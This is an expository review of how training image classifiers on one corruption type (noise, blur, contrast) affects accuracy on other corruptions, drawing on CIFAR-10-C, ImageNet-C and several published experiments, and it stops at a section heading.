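# Cross-corruption transfer when image classifiers are trained on one type of corruption

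## Image corruptions and how transfer between them is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers using pictures that already have labels. Researchers then test the classifier on pictures that were not used in training. Its accuracy is the share of test pictures it labels correctly, and its error is the remaining share.

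Training and test pictures usually come from the same collection, and most of them are clean. Pictures from ordinary use are often degraded by grain from a sensor in dim light, blur from a shaking hand, or fog. A *corruption* is a change like these that alters the look of an image but leaves its subject recognisable. People mostly cope with corruptions, but classifiers can do very badly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used fifty-layer network, mislabels 23.9% of clean photographs. With random grain added to the same photographs, at strengths from mild to severe, the network's error rate averages about 71%.

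An obvious remedy is to add grainy pictures to the training set. This is a form of *data augmentation*, which means randomly altering training pictures while keeping their labels, so that the network trains on more varied pictures than the original set contains. Mirroring and cropping are the standard examples. Augmentation also improves accuracy on clean pictures. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* reports an error of 18% for an early network without augmentation and 11% with it. For corrupted pictures, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant line of research.

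*Single-corruption training* is augmentation with only one type of corruption. Studies differ in how many of the training images they corrupt. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a separate network from scratch for each corruption. They applied the corruption throughout training, at a strength drawn at random for each image from the levels used in testing. The lowest level could be zero. Their salt-and-pepper noise, for example, had eight levels, from 0% to 95% of the pixels, so about one in eight training images had no noise. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, corrupted half the images in each training batch.

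Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016), in *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, fine-tuned a network that could already classify sharp photographs by continuing its training on blurred ones. When all the training pictures had the same heavy defocus blur, accuracy on sharp photographs fell from 90.88% to 16.10%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. Fine-tuning on a mix of sharp and blurred pictures barely reduced accuracy on sharp ones.

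### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Most measurements of transfer use CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, two benchmarks that Hendrycks and Dietterich built by corrupting the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has much larger photographs, and *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes its yearly recognition contest. The contest version has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, according to *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018).

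Both have the same 15 main corruptions, in four families. The noise family has Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. The blur family has defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur. The weather family has snow, frost, fog and brightness. The digital family has contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression artefacts. These groupings are partly convention. For example, *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) puts brightness under digital. Each family also has one extra corruption, which Hendrycks and Dietterich meant for tuning a method before the real test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturate (stronger or weaker colours).

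The table describes the corruptions most relevant to transfer. Two of the noises come from Geirhos and colleagues and are in neither benchmark.

| Corruption | What it does to the picture | Place in the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds an independent random value, drawn from a normal distribution, to every pixel | Main |
| Shot noise | Replaces each pixel with a random count centred on its true brightness, as when a sensor catches few particles of light | Main |
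| Impulse noise | Pushes a random fraction of the colour values to their minimum or maximum, which leaves coloured specks | Main |
| Speckle noise | Adds random values that tend to be larger where the pixel is brighter | Extra |
| Uniform noise | Adds a random value to each pixel, with all values between two limits equally likely | None |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Turns randomly chosen pixels black or white | None |
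| Defocus blur | Averages each pixel over a small disc, like a lens out of focus | Main |
| Gaussian blur | Averages each pixel with its neighbours, with less weight on distant ones | Extra |
| Glass blur | Shuffles nearby pixels, like frosted glass | Main |
| Motion blur | Smears the picture along a line | Main |
| Zoom blur | Averages the picture with slightly enlarged copies of itself | Main |
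| Fog | Lays a random cloud pattern over the picture and squeezes the picture's own range of brightness | Main |
| Contrast reduction | Pulls every pixel towards the picture's average colour | Main |

Some named corruptions change an image in more than one way. In the YAMLE software library's adapted copy of the benchmark code, the fog function adds the cloud layer and then scales all pixel values down to fit the permitted range. At the strongest setting, this leaves large images with about a quarter of their original contrast. Fog is therefore partly a contrast corruption, though a milder one than contrast reduction itself, which leaves 5% at its strongest. Geirhos and colleagues added uniform noise only after turning the picture grey and cutting its contrast to 30%, so a network trained on their uniform noise also trained on grey, low-contrast pictures.

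Every corruption comes at five strengths, or *severities*, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong), so 15 corruptions make 75 corrupted versions of each test picture. The strength at a given severity differs between the two benchmarks. On a pixel scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise in YAMLE's copy ranges from 0.04 to 0.10 for CIFAR-sized pictures and from 0.08 to 0.38 for large ones. The strongest Gaussian noise at CIFAR size falls between the first and second severities for large pictures. Difficulty also varies between corruptions at the same severity. AlexNet, the older network that Hendrycks and Dietterich used as a baseline, has an average error of 56.5% on brightness changes and 92.3% on impulse noise. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object.

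A result on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C may not hold on the other benchmark for other reasons too. Hendrycks and Dietterich warn in the notes to their code that improvements on CIFAR-10-C may be much less indicative of improvements on ImageNet-C. They also saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage, whereas the files of *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019) are plain numerical arrays. Small images remain popular because experiments on them are quick, and scores on them are now high. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*.

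### Why the test corruptions stay out of training

Both benchmarks have a rule against training on the test corruptions. They are meant to estimate how a classifier will perform on corruptions it has not seen in training, and a network trained on the test corruptions will look more robust than it is. Hendrycks and Dietterich do allow training with mirroring, cropping and other distortions such as uniform noise, and they ask researchers who train on the test corruptions anyway to say so.

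*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019), a similar benchmark of handwritten digits, shows how much accuracy depends on whether the tested corruption was included in training. A network trained on clean digits averaged 91.21% across the benchmark. Fine-tuning it on the tested corruption raised the average to 99.15%. Fine-tuning it instead on the other 30 corruptions in the collection gave an average of 92.58%, only 1.37 points above training on clean digits.

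Researchers still design experiments to keep the test corruptions out of training. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) studies systems that look for faulty objects. Its standard training recipe included zooming and brightness changes much like those in the test, so the researchers trained a second version without them and based their conclusions about robustness on that version. *BIRD* (2025) trains on the main corruptions and saves the four extras for the final test. This reverses the original plan but still keeps the training and test corruptions separate.

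The rule against training on the test corruptions no longer works for classifiers trained on huge collections of web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection and easily found images resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. A good score from a network trained this way may reflect exposure to similar images more than general robustness, so they built a new benchmark of artificial distortions. The same problem affects any study of transfer, because it is hard to tell what training on noise adds if the network has already been trained on an unknown number of noisy images. The cleanest measurements come from smaller, curated collections, where the experimenter controls which corruptions are included.

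Training on a single corruption deliberately breaks the benchmark rule, so the results do not belong in a ranking of robust classifiers. They show how much training on one corruption helps a classifier handle another.

### The transfer table

To measure transfer, an experimenter trains one network on each corruption, keeping the architecture and all other settings the same, and tests every network on every corruption. The accuracies go into a table with a row for each training corruption and a column for each test corruption. Another row gives the accuracies of the *clean-trained model*, which is trained the same way but without the corruptions under study. Geirhos and colleagues swap the rows and columns in their table.

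The diagonal cells hold the accuracy of the *specialists*, the networks tested on the same corruption they were trained on. This accuracy gives an idea of what is achievable under that corruption. Geirhos and colleagues treat it as a lower bound, since a better method might do better. It is still a demanding standard, because their specialists beat human observers by a large margin on the distortions they had trained on. The other cells show the *cross-corruption transfer*, which is the effect of training on corruption A on accuracy under corruption B.

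Two measures bring it out. Write acc(A, B) for the accuracy on corruption B of a network trained on A. The simpler measure is the change against the clean-trained model, in percentage points:

change(A, B) = acc(A, B) − acc(clean, B)

A positive value means that training on A helped on B, and a negative value means that it did harm. The second measure divides this change by the specialist's gain on the same test corruption:

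share(A, B) = change(A, B) / change(B, B)

A share of 100% means that training on A did as much for B as training on B itself.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three corruptions give this table of accuracies in per cent:

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 45 | 70 | 60 |
| A | 85 | 74 | 50 |
| B | 51 | 90 | 60 |
| C | 43 | 71 | 85 |

The network trained on A gains 40 points on A, gains 4 on B and loses 10 on C. In column B, the specialist gains 20 points, from 70 to 90, so training on A gives a fifth of the available improvement. In column C, the specialist gains 25 points, so the loss of 10 counts as −40%. Dividing by the 40 points gained on A would be a mistake, because that gain depends on how badly the clean-trained model did on A and not on how much room there was to improve on B or C.

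Transfer from A to B can differ from transfer from B to A, even in sign. Training on B gains 6 points on A, where the specialist gains 40, so transfer from B to A is 15%, compared with 20% from A to B.

The second measure is adapted from Laugros and colleagues, whose version differs in ways that affect how to read their results. They first divide each network's accuracy on corrupted pictures by its accuracy on clean ones, then compute the share in both directions, average the two and set any negative average to zero. This gives each pair of corruptions a single "overlapping score", which helps find corruptions that duplicate each other but doesn't show when training on one makes a network worse on the other. Dividing by clean accuracy can also mislead. If a network's clean accuracy drops from 90% to 80% while its accuracy on foggy pictures stays at 72%, the ratio rises from 0.8 to 0.9, although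 the network labels no more foggy pictures correctly than before.

Plain shares can also mislead when the clean-trained model already handles a corruption well. The specialist then has little to gain, and dividing by that small gain can turn a difference of a point or two into a large percentage. It is safer to read the two measures together. It is also safer to check which severities a table cell covers, since some experimenters average over all five and others, including Geirhos and colleagues, report a single intermediate severity.

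A single average over a row, such as the benchmarks' mean corruption error (mCE), would combine the 4 points gained on B with the 10 lost on C. The cells are kept separate because the experiments try to find out which are positive, which are negative, and why. Geirhos and colleagues found slight gains in a few off-diagonal cells and losses in others, and how similar two corruptions look to people was a poor predictor of which cells would gain.

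## From one noise to another, and from one blur to another

Experiments have found that training on one type of blur helps with another for most pairs of blurs, but the best-known experiment on a pair of noises found almost no transfer. One would expect transfer in both cases, because training on one corruption should help most with corruptions that resemble it, and two types of noise look much alike to a person, as do two types of blur.

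### Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise

The noise results come from the transfer table that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2018. They grouped ImageNet's narrow classes into 16 everyday ones, such as dog, chair and truck, which kept about a fifth of the training pictures. With 16 classes, a random guess is right 6.25% of the time. They then trained nine copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on one type of picture, for 100 epochs (passes through the training set).

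The table gives the percentage accuracy of six of these networks and of human observers. The tests used a contrast of 5%, Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 7 pixels, uniform noise of up to ±0.35 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of the pixels.

| Trained on | Clean colour | Low contrast | Blur | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
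| Clean colour pictures | 96.7 | 13.1 | 21.1 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Clean grey pictures | 90.6 | 14.2 | 24.7 | 7.3 | 6.4 |
| Low contrast | 50.0 | 89.4 | 29.9 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| Blur | 86.1 | 39.8 | 92.6 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Uniform noise | 8.1 | 29.0 | 20.6 | 80.3 | 6.2 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 10.4 | 28.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 79.4 |
| Human observers | 88.5 | 47.6 | 49.8 | 45.6 | not tested |

The networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise and on uniform noise each labelled about 80% of pictures correctly under their own noise. Under the other noise, the salt-and-pepper network labelled 10.2% correctly and the uniform-noise network 6.2%, which is chance. The network trained on clean colour pictures was also at chance under both. Training on salt-and-pepper noise therefore gave about 5% of the gain over chance that training on uniform noise gave when both were tested on uniform noise, and there was no transfer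 in the other direction.

A difference in contrast cannot explain this, because Geirhos and colleagues added both noises to grey pictures at 30% contrast. The low contrast does affect other results in the table. Both noise-trained networks were close to chance on clean colour pictures because their training never included a picture at full contrast. Missing colour is not the main cause, since they did no better on clean grey pictures. On low-contrast pictures they scored about 29%, twice the score of the networks trained on clean pictures. This does not show a benefit of noise training, because the noisy training pictures were also low in contrast.

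Transfer between the two noises may fail because they damage a picture in different ways. At 30% contrast, every original pixel lies between 0.35 and 0.65. Salt-and-pepper noise sets some pixels to 0 or 1, so the damaged pixels always stand out, and the pixels around them are intact. A network could do well by ignoring the extreme values. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a moderate amount, so ignoring extremes would achieve little. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other researchers later objected that the noise was too strong for any transfer to show.

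Geirhos and colleagues also trained eight networks on uniform noise for half of the images and on one other type of picture for the rest, for 200 epochs instead of 100. These networks scored between 82.5% and 85.4% on uniform noise, compared with 80.3% for the original specialist. A ninth network, trained for 200 epochs on uniform noise alone, reached 89.8%, so longer training is enough to account for the improvement, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. All of these networks that trained without salt-and-pepper noise stayed at chance on it.

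In the other follow-up, each network trained on every type of image except one. The network trained without uniform noise labelled only 11.0% of images correctly under that noise, even though its training included eight other types: clean colour, greyscale, low contrast, two kinds of filtering, scrambled phase, rotation and salt-and-pepper noise. The network trained without salt-and-pepper noise reached 13.6% on that noise. Both did well on the types they were trained on. When training included the tested noise, accuracy was above 70%, so the networks had enough capacity to handle both noises.

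### How people compare

People classified images with uniform noise far more accurately than a clean-trained network did. Geirhos and colleagues showed each picture for a fifth of a second, followed it with a noise pattern to interrupt further visual processing, and asked observers to choose one of the 16 classes. At the noise level in the table, the observers were right 45.6% of the time, almost 35 percentage points below the specialist. There are no human results for salt-and-pepper noise, so the claim that people would do about equally well on both noises is based on an informal comparison.

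Specialist networks do not always beat people. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, fine-tuned three networks on noisy or blurred pictures of ten dog breeds, but people were still much more accurate. The networks had only 25 training pictures per breed, and people could look for as long as they liked. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, used an easier test with broader animal classes and a viewing time of a tenth of a second. Fine-tuned networks came close to human accuracy in that test, except under the strongest noise and blur.

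Networks and people can also differ in which type of noise is harder for them. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, compared pixel noise with a cloudier noise that has the same balance of coarse and fine detail as natural pictures. They mixed pictures with each noise and measured how much of the mixture had to be picture for accuracy to reach 50%. Eight standard networks needed 54% picture with pixel noise and 45% with cloudy noise. People needed only 26% and 32%, so the cloudy noise was harder for them. After training on both noises and on clean pictures, the network VGG-19 outperformed all 20 human participants with both types of noise.

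By 2021, some networks had largely closed the gap without training of this kind. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) reviews a retest of 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images. Networks trained on at least 14 million images were close to human accuracy overall, and two exceeded it, but none came close on blurred images. Because collections of that size may contain noisy pictures, the retest does not show whether the networks can handle a type of noise that was absent from training.

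### Defocus, camera shake and motion blur

Blurs transfer to each other much more readily. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) measured this with VGG-16, a sixteen-layer network already trained on sharp ImageNet photographs. The researchers fine-tuned copies of it for three epochs on different mixtures of sharp and blurred pictures. They simulated defocus, which spreads each point into a disc; motion blur, which smears it along a straight line; and camera shake, which smears it along a random curved path. The table gives accuracy in per cent, again allowing five guesses per picture. The disc radii are in pixels, and the motion blur is horizontal and 8 pixels long.

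| Fine-tuned on | Sharp | Defocus, radius 4 | Defocus, radius 8 | Camera shake | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 90.9 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 83.3 |
| Sharp and defocus 4 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 66.9 | 73.2 | 81.1 |
| Sharp and defocus 8 | 91.0 | 85.4 | 87.9 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
| Sharp and defocus 2, 4, 6 and 8 | 90.6 | 89.4 | 87.0 | 80.8 | 80.7 |
| Sharp and camera shake | 90.6 | 87.8 | 82.4 | 88.8 | 88.5 |
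| Defocus 8 only | 16.1 | 67.0 | 88.4 | 60.5 | 28.0 |

Fine-tuning on either defocus or camera shake improved accuracy on the other. Fine-tuning on camera shake raised accuracy under heavy defocus by 21 points, about 80% of the gain from fine-tuning on sharp pictures and heavy defocus. Fine-tuning on the range of defocus blurs raised accuracy under camera shake by 12 points, about 59% of the gain from fine-tuning on camera shake itself.

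The strength of a blur could matter more than its type. Fine-tuning on moderate defocus, with a radius of 4, added only 6 points under defocus of radius 8, but more than three times as much under camera shake, a different type of blur.

Motion blur was the exception. Fine-tuning on camera shake improved accuracy on motion blur by 5 points, but every mixture with defocus reduced it by 2 or 3 points. The researchers suggest that the direction of the blur causes the difference. A disc removes fine detail equally in all directions, whereas a straight streak removes it only along its own length. Some camera-shake paths are probably close to straight, which would explain why that training helped. However, the camera-shake training set had 10,000 different paths and the defocus set had at most four discs, so variety alone might have produced some of the advantage.

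The severe losses in the last row come mostly from another cause, the lack of sharp pictures in the training mixture. The network fine-tuned only on heavy defocus lost 55 points on motion blur and 14 on milder defocus. When the mixture also contained sharp pictures, the loss on motion blur shrank to under 3 points, and accuracy on milder defocus rose. Adding them lowered accuracy on heavy defocus itself by only half a point. A study that trains only on corrupted images may therefore overstate how much one blur interferes with another.

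Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, found the same pattern when they trained networks from scratch. They mainly used AlexNet, with the 16 classes of Geirhos and colleagues. A version trained only on Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 4 pixels did well only on blurs of about that strength. A version trained on equal numbers of blurred and sharp images was accurate on sharp images and across a wide range of blurs, much as people are. Starting with blurred images and gradually sharpening them, to imitate a baby's developing eyesight, was only very slightly better than training on sharp images. With 1,000 classes instead of 16, mixed training helped over a narrower range of blur strengths.

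Mixed training appears to work by making the network's internal response to a blurred picture resemble its response to the sharp original. The 2016 study recorded which units were active at five depths in VGG-16. In the original network, the sharp and blurred versions of an example picture produced different patterns at every depth. After fine-tuning, the patterns still differed in the early layers but were similar in the deepest ones. Yoshihara and colleagues found a related effect across 1,600 test pictures. In AlexNet trained only on sharp pictures, the responses to the sharp and blurred versions of a picture grew less alike through the middle layers, while mixed training kept them alike. A network that responds this way doesn't need separate processing for each type of blur, which may help explain how training on defocus could help with camera shake.

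This similarity has limits even when the blur stays the same. Yoshihara and colleagues trained another network on blurred and sharp pictures of 15 classes but only sharp pictures of the sixteenth. It correctly classified 19% of blurred pictures of that class, about three times the chance rate, and 78% of blurred pictures of the other classes. When they withheld the blurred pictures for half the classes, accuracy on blurred pictures of those classes fell to 5%, slightly below chance. This is probably because blur had become a clue to the label. If no blurred training picture is ever a dog, the network can reduce its training error by ruling out "dog" whenever a picture is blurred. This could also happen in practice if a training set has corrupted pictures of some subjects and only clean pictures of others.

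### From blur to noise

Blur removes fine detail and pixel noise adds it, so transfer between them looks much less promising. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, tested this transfer by fine-tuning VGG-16 on Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur, with half of each batch left clean. They chose the corruption strength at random for each training image, then tested each network at ten strengths on four photo datasets. Their score is in effect the average accuracy over those strengths, and a network that is always right scores 1.00.

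| Collection | Noise: clean-trained | Noise: blur-tuned | Noise: noise-tuned | Blur: clean-trained | Blur: noise-tuned | Blur: blur-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Scene67 (indoor scenes) | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| 50 ImageNet classes | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

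Blur training changed the noise score by between −0.03 and +0.03, while noise training raised it by between 0.20 and 0.29. Transfer from noise to blur was similarly small. Neither kind of training probably did much for the other corruption, since the transfer effects were close to zero and their signs changed from one collection to the next.

Dodge and Karam also tested which layers need to differ between the noise and blur specialists. They combined three networks, tuned to clean, noisy and blurred pictures, with a small fourth network that estimates how much weight to give each one for a given picture. They then made the three networks share some layers. On Caltech101, sharing only the last few layers gave an average score of 0.77, as good as three fully separate networks, while sharing only the earlier layers gave 0.64. Adapting to noise or blur therefore depended mainly on the earlier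 layers, which pick out edges, textures and other local patterns.

The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on blur did no better on noise, scoring 7.3% on uniform noise and 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise. By 2018, two quite different experiments had found no useful transfer from blur to noise.

A larger study, *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* (Jang and Tong, 2024), found the opposite. Jang and Tong trained eight network designs from scratch on greyscale ImageNet pictures. They trained one version of each design on sharp pictures only. They trained another on weak blur, which left 69% of the pictures sharp and blurred most of the others only slightly, to imitate how often things are out of focus in daily life. They trained a third on strong blur, with equal numbers of sharp pictures and pictures blurred with standard deviations of 1, 2, 4 and 8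 pixels. They then tested all the networks on the 15 main and four extra corruptions of ImageNet-C.

Strong blur training made the networks much more accurate on all four noises (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle). It also helped on all five blurs (including glass, motion and zoom blur), pixelation, JPEG compression and elastic stretching. It did not help with fog, snow, frost, brightness changes, contrast reduction, saturation or spatter. Weak blur training produced smaller gains, but on all 19 corruptions.

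Jang and Tong present these results as evidence against the claim that training on one kind of degradation does not generalise to others. The results refute that claim as a general rule, but they do not contradict the specific finding about salt-and-pepper and uniform noise, because no network in the study was trained on one type of noise and tested on another.

The disagreement about blur and noise is harder to resolve. Noise strength may explain the result of Geirhos and colleagues. Their uniform noise has a standard deviation of about 0.20, but on a picture at 30% contrast it is as disruptive as noise of about 0.67 at full contrast. The strongest Gaussian noise for large pictures in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of only 0.38. A clear benefit at ImageNet-C's noise levels could disappear under much stronger noise.

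Noise strength cannot explain Dodge and Karam's result in the same way, because the noise in their tests went up to 100 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255 (0.39 on a scale of 0 to 1), about the same as in ImageNet-C. Their training, however, was very different from Jang and Tong's. Dodge and Karam started from a network already trained on sharp pictures and adjusted it in small steps on small collections, two of which had only 25 training pictures per class. Jang and Tong included blurred pictures from the start and trained on all of ImageNet for 70 epochs. A network adjusted briefly may learn to recognise blurred pictures while still relying mostly on fine detail, which noise disrupts. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment has isolated the difference in training.

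Jang and Tong's measurements fit this explanation. They showed the networks striped patterns and recorded which *spatial frequency* (how closely spaced the stripes were) each unit responded to most strongly. Units in the networks trained on sharp pictures responded most to fine stripes, while those in the networks trained on strong blur responded most to broad ones. A network that relies on broad patterns should be less affected by noise that varies from pixel to pixel.

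The two studies that trained networks from scratch also disagree about contrast. Jang and Tong found that training on strong blur did not help with contrast reduction. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on blur raised accuracy on low-contrast pictures to 39.8%, compared with 14.2% for the network trained on clean grey pictures. The disagreement may come from the different ranges of blur. Geirhos and colleagues used standard deviations of up to 40 pixels, which reduce a picture about 250 pixels across to a few faint patches of light and dark, so their training pictures were low in contrast as well as blurred. Jang and Tong stopped at 8 pixels, which preserves much more of the contrast.

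Jang and Tong found a gain on motion blur, whereas the 2016 study found a small loss from training on defocus. The 2016 test blurred images with a short streak, and the original network already scored 83.3% on them, only 7.6 points below its accuracy on sharp images, so there was little room for improvement. ImageNet-C's motion blur covers a wider range of strengths.

Strong blur training also gave some protection against *adversarial noise*, tiny pixel changes that an attacker calculates to cause a wrong answer. In one of the two attacks that Jang and Tong tried, average accuracy was 4.5% for the standard networks, 7.1% after weak blur training and 12.0% after strong blur training, so all of them were still very easy to fool.

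Training on a mix of blurred and sharp pictures has a narrower benefit when pictures are altered in other ways. When Yoshihara and colleagues filtered pictures to leave only details of a certain size, mixed training helped AlexNet over a wider range of sizes than the other kinds of training did. But it had little effect when only the finest details remained, and people did much better than AlexNet on those pictures. It had no effect when the researchers covered alternate squares of a picture with grey, although people can usually recognise an object from the visible parts.

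The two research groups also tested whether blur training makes networks rely more on an object's shape. They used pictures that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a bottle covered in clock faces. Networks trained on sharp pictures tend to name the texture, whereas people tend to name the shape. Yoshihara and colleagues found a slight shift towards shape with 16 classes and almost none with 1,000. Jang and Tong found a small shift after weak blur training, but after strong blur training their networks chose the shape more than 60% of the time. The heavier blur is the most likely reason for the larger shift, since it removes most texture from the training pictures but leaves the outlines of large objects.

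## How noise strength and the training mix change the result

The networks that showed almost no transfer between salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise were trained on strong noise and very few clean pictures. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) instead kept half of the training pictures clean and tuned the strength of the noise. Their networks improved on types of noise that were absent from training and, on average, on blur, weather and digital corruptions too.

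### Gaussian noise on half of the pictures

Rusak and colleagues started with a ResNet-50 already trained on clean ImageNet pictures. They fine-tuned it in small steps for 30 to 90 epochs, on batches where half the pictures were clean and half had Gaussian noise. They also fine-tuned a copy on speckle noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ImageNet-C results averaged over all five severities.

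| Fine-tuned on | Clean pictures | All 15 corruptions | The 12 outside the noise family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Speckle noise | 75.8 | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| Gaussian noise, five values of sigma | 76.1 | 49.2 | 45.2 |
| Gaussian noise, sigma 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 |

With sigma at 0.5, accuracy over the whole benchmark rose by 10.2 points and clean accuracy barely changed. About three-fifths of that rise came from the three noise corruptions, including Gaussian noise, which was used in training. Accuracy on the other 12 corruptions rose by 4.8 points on average, but some gained about 10 points and others gained nothing.

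The speckle-trained network gives a cleaner test of transfer between types of noise, because speckle noise is not one of the 15 main corruptions. Its accuracy was 55% on Gaussian noise, 58% on shot noise and 49% on impulse noise, up from 29%, 27% and 24% before fine-tuning. The gain on Gaussian noise was about two-thirds of the gain from fine-tuning on the benchmark's own Gaussian noise levels. Speckle and shot noise are similar, since both tend to be stronger where the picture is brighter. Impulse noise looks quite different, yet accuracy on it doubled. On corruptions other than noise, speckle training added only 2.2 points.

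Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned separate networks at fixed values of sigma up to about 0.8. Accuracy peaked at a sigma of around 0.5, whether or not the average included the noise corruptions. That is stronger than the strongest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, which has a sigma of 0.38. Their explanation is that weak noise leaves the pictures too similar to clean ones, while very strong noise makes the network overfit, adapting too closely to the noise it trained on.

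They also tried drawing sigma at random for each picture from the benchmark's five values, which range from 0.08 to 0.38. This network did better on noise than the one trained at 0.5, with 67% on Gaussian noise compared with 58%. It did worse outside the noise family, with a gain of 2.9 points instead of 4.8. The lower average strength could explain part of that difference, but they also tried two sets of values that extended to 0.5 and 0.6 and still concluded that mixing strengths hurt results outside the noise family.

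The best sigma depends on the images. It was also about 0.5 for the handwritten digits of MNIST-C, but *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports only 0.1 for CIFAR-10-C when half of the training images are noisy. A likely reason is that CIFAR-10 images have few pixels over which the noise can average out. MNIST images are just as small, but their white strokes on black remain visible under much stronger noise.

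### What differed from the 2018 experiment

Rusak and colleagues attribute the contrast with Geirhos and colleagues mainly to noise strength, but the two experiments differed in many other ways.

| | Geirhos and colleagues | Rusak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training noise | Uniform or salt-and-pepper | Gaussian or speckle |
| Pictures under the noise | Grey, at 30% contrast | Colour, at full contrast |
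| Noise strength | A range of levels, up to 95% of pixels for salt-and-pepper | Sigma of 0.5 in the best network |
| Training pictures without noise | About one in eight for salt-and-pepper, all grey and low in contrast | Half, all unaltered |
| Starting point | Random settings | A network already trained on clean pictures |
| Classes | 16 | 1,000 |
| Test of transfer | The other noise at one strong level, and several other alterations | 15 corruptions at five severities |

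Noise strength is the only factor they isolated, by changing sigma and keeping everything else the same. Training from scratch for 120 epochs gave worse results than fine-tuning, but they give no figures, so it is unclear whether the transfer shrank or disappeared. They did not vary the share of clean images, the contrast or the number of classes, and they did not train on uniform or salt-and-pepper noise.

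They tested networks on both Gaussian and uniform noise by adding a random noise pattern to each picture, increasing its size until the network gave a wrong answer, and taking the median size over the test pictures. The median was 39.0 with Gaussian noise and 39.1 with uniform noise for the clean-trained network, and 74.8 and 74.9 for the network trained on Gaussian noise at sigma 0.5. The benefit of Gaussian-noise training therefore carried over fully to uniform noise. At full contrast and moderate strength, the two noises have almost the same effect on a network.

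An earlier experiment helps to separate noise strength from the rest of the design. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports Gaussian-noise training of InceptionV3, another standard network. The researchers trained it from scratch with noise on every picture, drawing sigma at random between 0 and 0.4. Rusak and colleagues then applied their own method to InceptionV3 with sigma fixed at 0.4. Averaging the separate accuracies on the saved ImageNet-C files gives this comparison, in per cent:

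| InceptionV3 network | The 3 noises | The 12 other corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, clean-trained | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| 2019, noise on every picture | 38.9 | 43.4 |
| 2020, clean-trained | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| 2020, noise on half of the pictures | 59.9 | 46.9 |

Outside the noise family, the 2019 and 2020 methods gained similar amounts, 4.0 and 4.9 points. Most of the newer method's advantage is on the noises, where it gained almost 20 points and the older one gained less than 4. File compression caused much of the older network's poor performance on noise. It scored 67.5% on Gaussian noise applied just before testing, but only 40.3% on the benchmark's saved JPEG files. Rusak and colleagues describe the 2019 improvement as weak, which is fair for the overall score. But on blur, weather and digital corruptions, training from scratch with noise on every picture worked nearly as well as their own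 design.

### Overfitting to the strength of the noise

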